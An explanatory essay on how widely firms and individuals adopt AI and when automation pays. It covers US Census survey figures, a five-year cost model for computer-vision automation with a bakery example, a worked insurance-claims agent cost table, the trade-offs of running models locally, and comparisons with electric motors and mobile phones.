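The best official figures come from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Adoption stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses the same survey.

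Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones. The Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" but now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so an office that uses a chatbot to write adverts counts as using AI.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than smaller ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the October data release and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

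Other surveys give much higher figures because they measure something different. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18% of firms had adopted it. These figures can differ because large firms employ more people and some employees use chatbots without their managers' knowledge. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for AI in September, but this figure seems to come from Ramp's customers, who are probably more eager than most businesses to adopt new software.

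Even the firms that use AI mostly use it in limited ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a longer version of the Census survey. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help with existing tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. About 18% of firms used AI, so at most 8% of all firms used it in four or more functions. Only around one in ten businesses responded, so these figures may be off by a few points. In the same paper, weighting firms by employment raises the share using AI to 32%.

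Adoption sped up after May 2026, just as average token prices began to fall by half. Adoption rose by at most three points in the five and a half months before then, and by more than four points in the five months after. Cheaper tokens may have helped a little, but better models also came out in those months. Small firms also tend to buy fixed-price monthly subscriptions, and a lower token price does not change the subscription price.

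### When automating a task pays

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, built the most detailed early model of whether a firm should replace human work with AI. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were better understood than those of language models. They identified 420 tasks that vision systems might do, such as checking products for damage, and asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be to replace a human.

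In the model, a firm automates a task only if the system costs less over five years than the pay for the time workers spend on it. The cost of the system is:

cost = E + D + T + the sum, for t = 0 to 4, of [(M + D′) ÷ 1.05^t + (R + T′) ÷ (1.05 × 1.22)^t]

E is the engineering work to build the system, D the data and T the computing to train it. M is yearly maintenance, D′ and T′ are the data and computing for retraining it once a year, and R is the computing to run it. The 1.05 discounts later costs by 5% a year, and the 1.22 reflects the falling price of computing. (Dividing by 1.22 makes computing about 18% cheaper each year, not the 22% they intended, but this hardly affects the results.)

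Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save $14,400 a year, or about $65,000 over five years after discounting. They estimate engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Excluding data costs, that comes to $2.9 million over the same period, over 40 times the saving.

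In the model, computing costs about 40 cents for each hour of human work replaced. The five bakers spend about 600 hours a year on the checks, so running the system would cost the bakery only about $240 a year. The bakery would keep its bakers even if computing were free.

Across the US economy, Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate 23% of the work, measured by pay. They then varied the assumptions:

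| Assumption | Share of vision work worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system at 2023 costs | 23% |
| The system produces twice as much value as the worker | 30% |
| The most helpful single change in costs, such as 80% cheaper engineering | Up to 33% |
| Free data and computing, and a small engineering team | 49% |
| One system does each task for the whole economy | 88% |

The last row matters most because a $2.9 million system is far too expensive for one bakery but cheap if 10,000 bakeries share it. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such sharing would happen quickly, because a seller has to persuade thousands of separate firms, and a system trained in one workplace may fail in another.

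They also worked out how fast automation would spread if the cost of whole systems, not only computing, fell each year. With a 50% yearly fall, half of the work would be worth automating by 2026, while with a 10% fall the share would still be under half in 2042. Token prices have fallen much faster than 50% a year, but engineering and data make up most of the cost, and neither has a record of falling nearly that fast. As computing becomes a smaller share of the total cost, further falls in its price reduce that total by less.

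### What has changed since 2024

General-purpose models have weakened the assumption that a firm needs its own AI system, but using them to save labour can still require engineering. A baker can photograph a sack of flour and ask a chatbot whether it looks spoiled, for a fraction of a cent and with no engineering, but she can look at the flour herself faster than she can take out her phone. To save any labour, the bakery would need a camera that monitors the ingredients and a way to act on the images, which brings back much of the engineering cost.

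Language work has changed more, because a general model can often draft a letter or summarise a contract without special training. Svanberg and colleagues expected this, though they thought many firms would still have to teach a model about their own products. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* also argues that AI has to be fitted to each business. It estimates that vision systems could technically do 80% of the tasks, but that customisation costs reduce the share worth automating to 23%. Coding agents now do some of that customising, but in the 2024 model even an 80% cut in engineering costs would not raise the share above a third.

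In a newer paper from the same MIT group, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They estimated that about 11% of vision work would be worth automating for a firm acting alone. Most of the saving comes from partial automation, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. The 11% and the earlier 23% rest on different cost estimates, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation became less attractive. Li and colleagues also found that much more of the work is worth automating when many firms share one system.

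### The token bill beside the other costs

The same reasoning applies to an office that wants to use an AI agent. Suppose an insurance employee costs $40 an hour and takes 15 minutes to process a claim, so each claim costs $10. An agent could prepare the claim for 50 cents of tokens, and the employee would check it in three minutes. If the software costs as much as the cheapest setup in Svanberg and colleagues' model, the office would spend $165,000 to build it and $122,840 a year to maintain it, or about $156,000 a year over five years, ignoring interest.

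| Cost per claim | 100,000 claims a year | 2,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Checking | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Building and maintaining the software | $1.56 | $77.92 |
| Total | $4.06 | $80.42 |
| Total if tokens cost 90% less | $3.61 | $79.97 |

The large insurer saves about $6 a claim and should go ahead with the agent at either token price. The small insurer has too few claims to justify it at either price. The agent breaks even at about 20,800 claims a year, and free tokens would lower that only to 19,500. The small insurer would do better to rent finished software from a company that spreads the cost over many customers.

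Checking can matter more than the token price too. If the agent made so many mistakes that the employee needed ten minutes per claim, checking would cost $6.67 and use up most of the saving. A more reliable model that used three times as many tokens would add only $1 and could bring the checking back to three minutes. For work like this, a firm has good reason to pay more for tokens. (The figures ignore the cost of retraining staff and changing procedures, which can easily exceed the cost of the software in the first year.)

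The cost of tokens matters much more when a task needs no checking or uses a very large number of them. Tokens make up nearly all the spending of a company that sorts millions of messages automatically, or of a start-up whose product is a coding agent.

### Running a model on one's own device

People can also avoid token prices by running a small open-weight model on a phone or laptop. Once they have downloaded it, the model works offline and they pay only for electricity. The World Bank recommends a similar approach for developing countries, which it calls "small AI": affordable models for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs.

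Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested how far such models can replace the cloud. They gave over 20 models about a million questions, including 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts. For questions with a known answer, a model had to answer correctly. For open-ended chat, an AI judge had to rate its response at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger model.

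The best local model succeeded on 23.2% of questions in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. It did better on chat (88.9%) than on a large set of reasoning questions (64.9%). That suits most users. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which 77% of ChatGPT requests were for practical guidance, information or help with writing.

The headline figure of 88.7% is less useful because it counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right, and a real user doesn't know in advance which of 20 models to ask. All the main tests used single questions, so they provide little evidence about long agent tasks.

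The best local model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, needs an expensive machine. It has about 120 billion parameters, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran it on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Apple charged roughly $3,500 for such a machine in 2025, which would pay for about 14 years of a $20 monthly subscription. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on a mid-priced phone, but the one they tested answered only about half of the questions. The memory shortage is making the hardware for local models more expensive just as the models are becoming good enough to use.

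Data centres also remain more energy-efficient. When both ran the same models one request at a time, Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.4 times as many correct answers per watt as the Apple chip, and the gap was similar on agent tasks. Processing 64 requests together in a data centre, which a laptop with one user can't do, gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers for the same energy as processing them one at a time.

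Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a system that sends easy questions to small local models and hard ones to a large model in the cloud. The system cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model, even when it sorted only 80% of questions correctly. But most of the saving came from using smaller models, not from running them locally. A cloud provider can save in the same way by sending easy questions to a small model in its own data centre.

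Local models are therefore most useful for people who already own a good device and want privacy, or who lose their connection often. Someone with a cheap phone and a working connection is better off with a free chatbot.

### Electric motors and mobile phones

Earlier technologies spread at very different speeds once they got cheaper. Electric motors provided under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened. Their share reached about half around 1920 and about 80% by 1929. Electricity became cheaper through much of this period, but old factories gained little from cheaper motors.

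At first, factory owners replaced the central steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Rearranging the factory, which Narayanan and Kapoor stress, became practical only when each machine had its own motor, and many owners put it off until they needed a new building. Svanberg and colleagues leave this kind of long-term change out of their model and give electricity as their example of it.

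Mobile phones spread much faster. When service began in India in 1995, a call cost about 16 rupees a minute. By the end of the 2000s it cost one rupee or less, and subscriptions had risen from about 3.6 million in 2000 to about 750 million in 2010, though some people had more than one. Use rose within a few years of prices falling. Prepaid plans also helped, because people could buy a few minutes at a time. Phone companies first had to build masts across the country, but customers did not have to reorganise anything, because they already knew whom they wanted to call.

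Chatbots have spread more like phones did. Less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people were using generative AI. Firms are more like the old factories, since a quarter use AI somewhere but few use it throughout. They may move faster than the factory owners did, because changing software is easier than putting up a building and AI agents can do part of the work. Still, the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* is plausible for firms, though it has mostly not happened for individuals.

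### Where a lower price would bring in more users

In rich countries, price no longer stops people from using a chatbot. It still limits many people in middle-income countries to the free plan, as the $4.50 plan in India suggests. In the poorest countries, a phone, a data plan and reliable electricity each cost more than the AI. In every country, the best models are too expensive for people on ordinary incomes to use heavily, and companies keep releasing new ones at the same high price.

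Price determines adoption mainly among firms that use AI in very large volumes or sell it as part of a product. Most other firms spend more on fitting AI into their work and checking its output than on the AI itself. Another tenfold fall in token prices would probably bring in many more users in India than in France. It would help a start-up that makes software for small insurers more than the insurers themselves, at least until they can buy that software.
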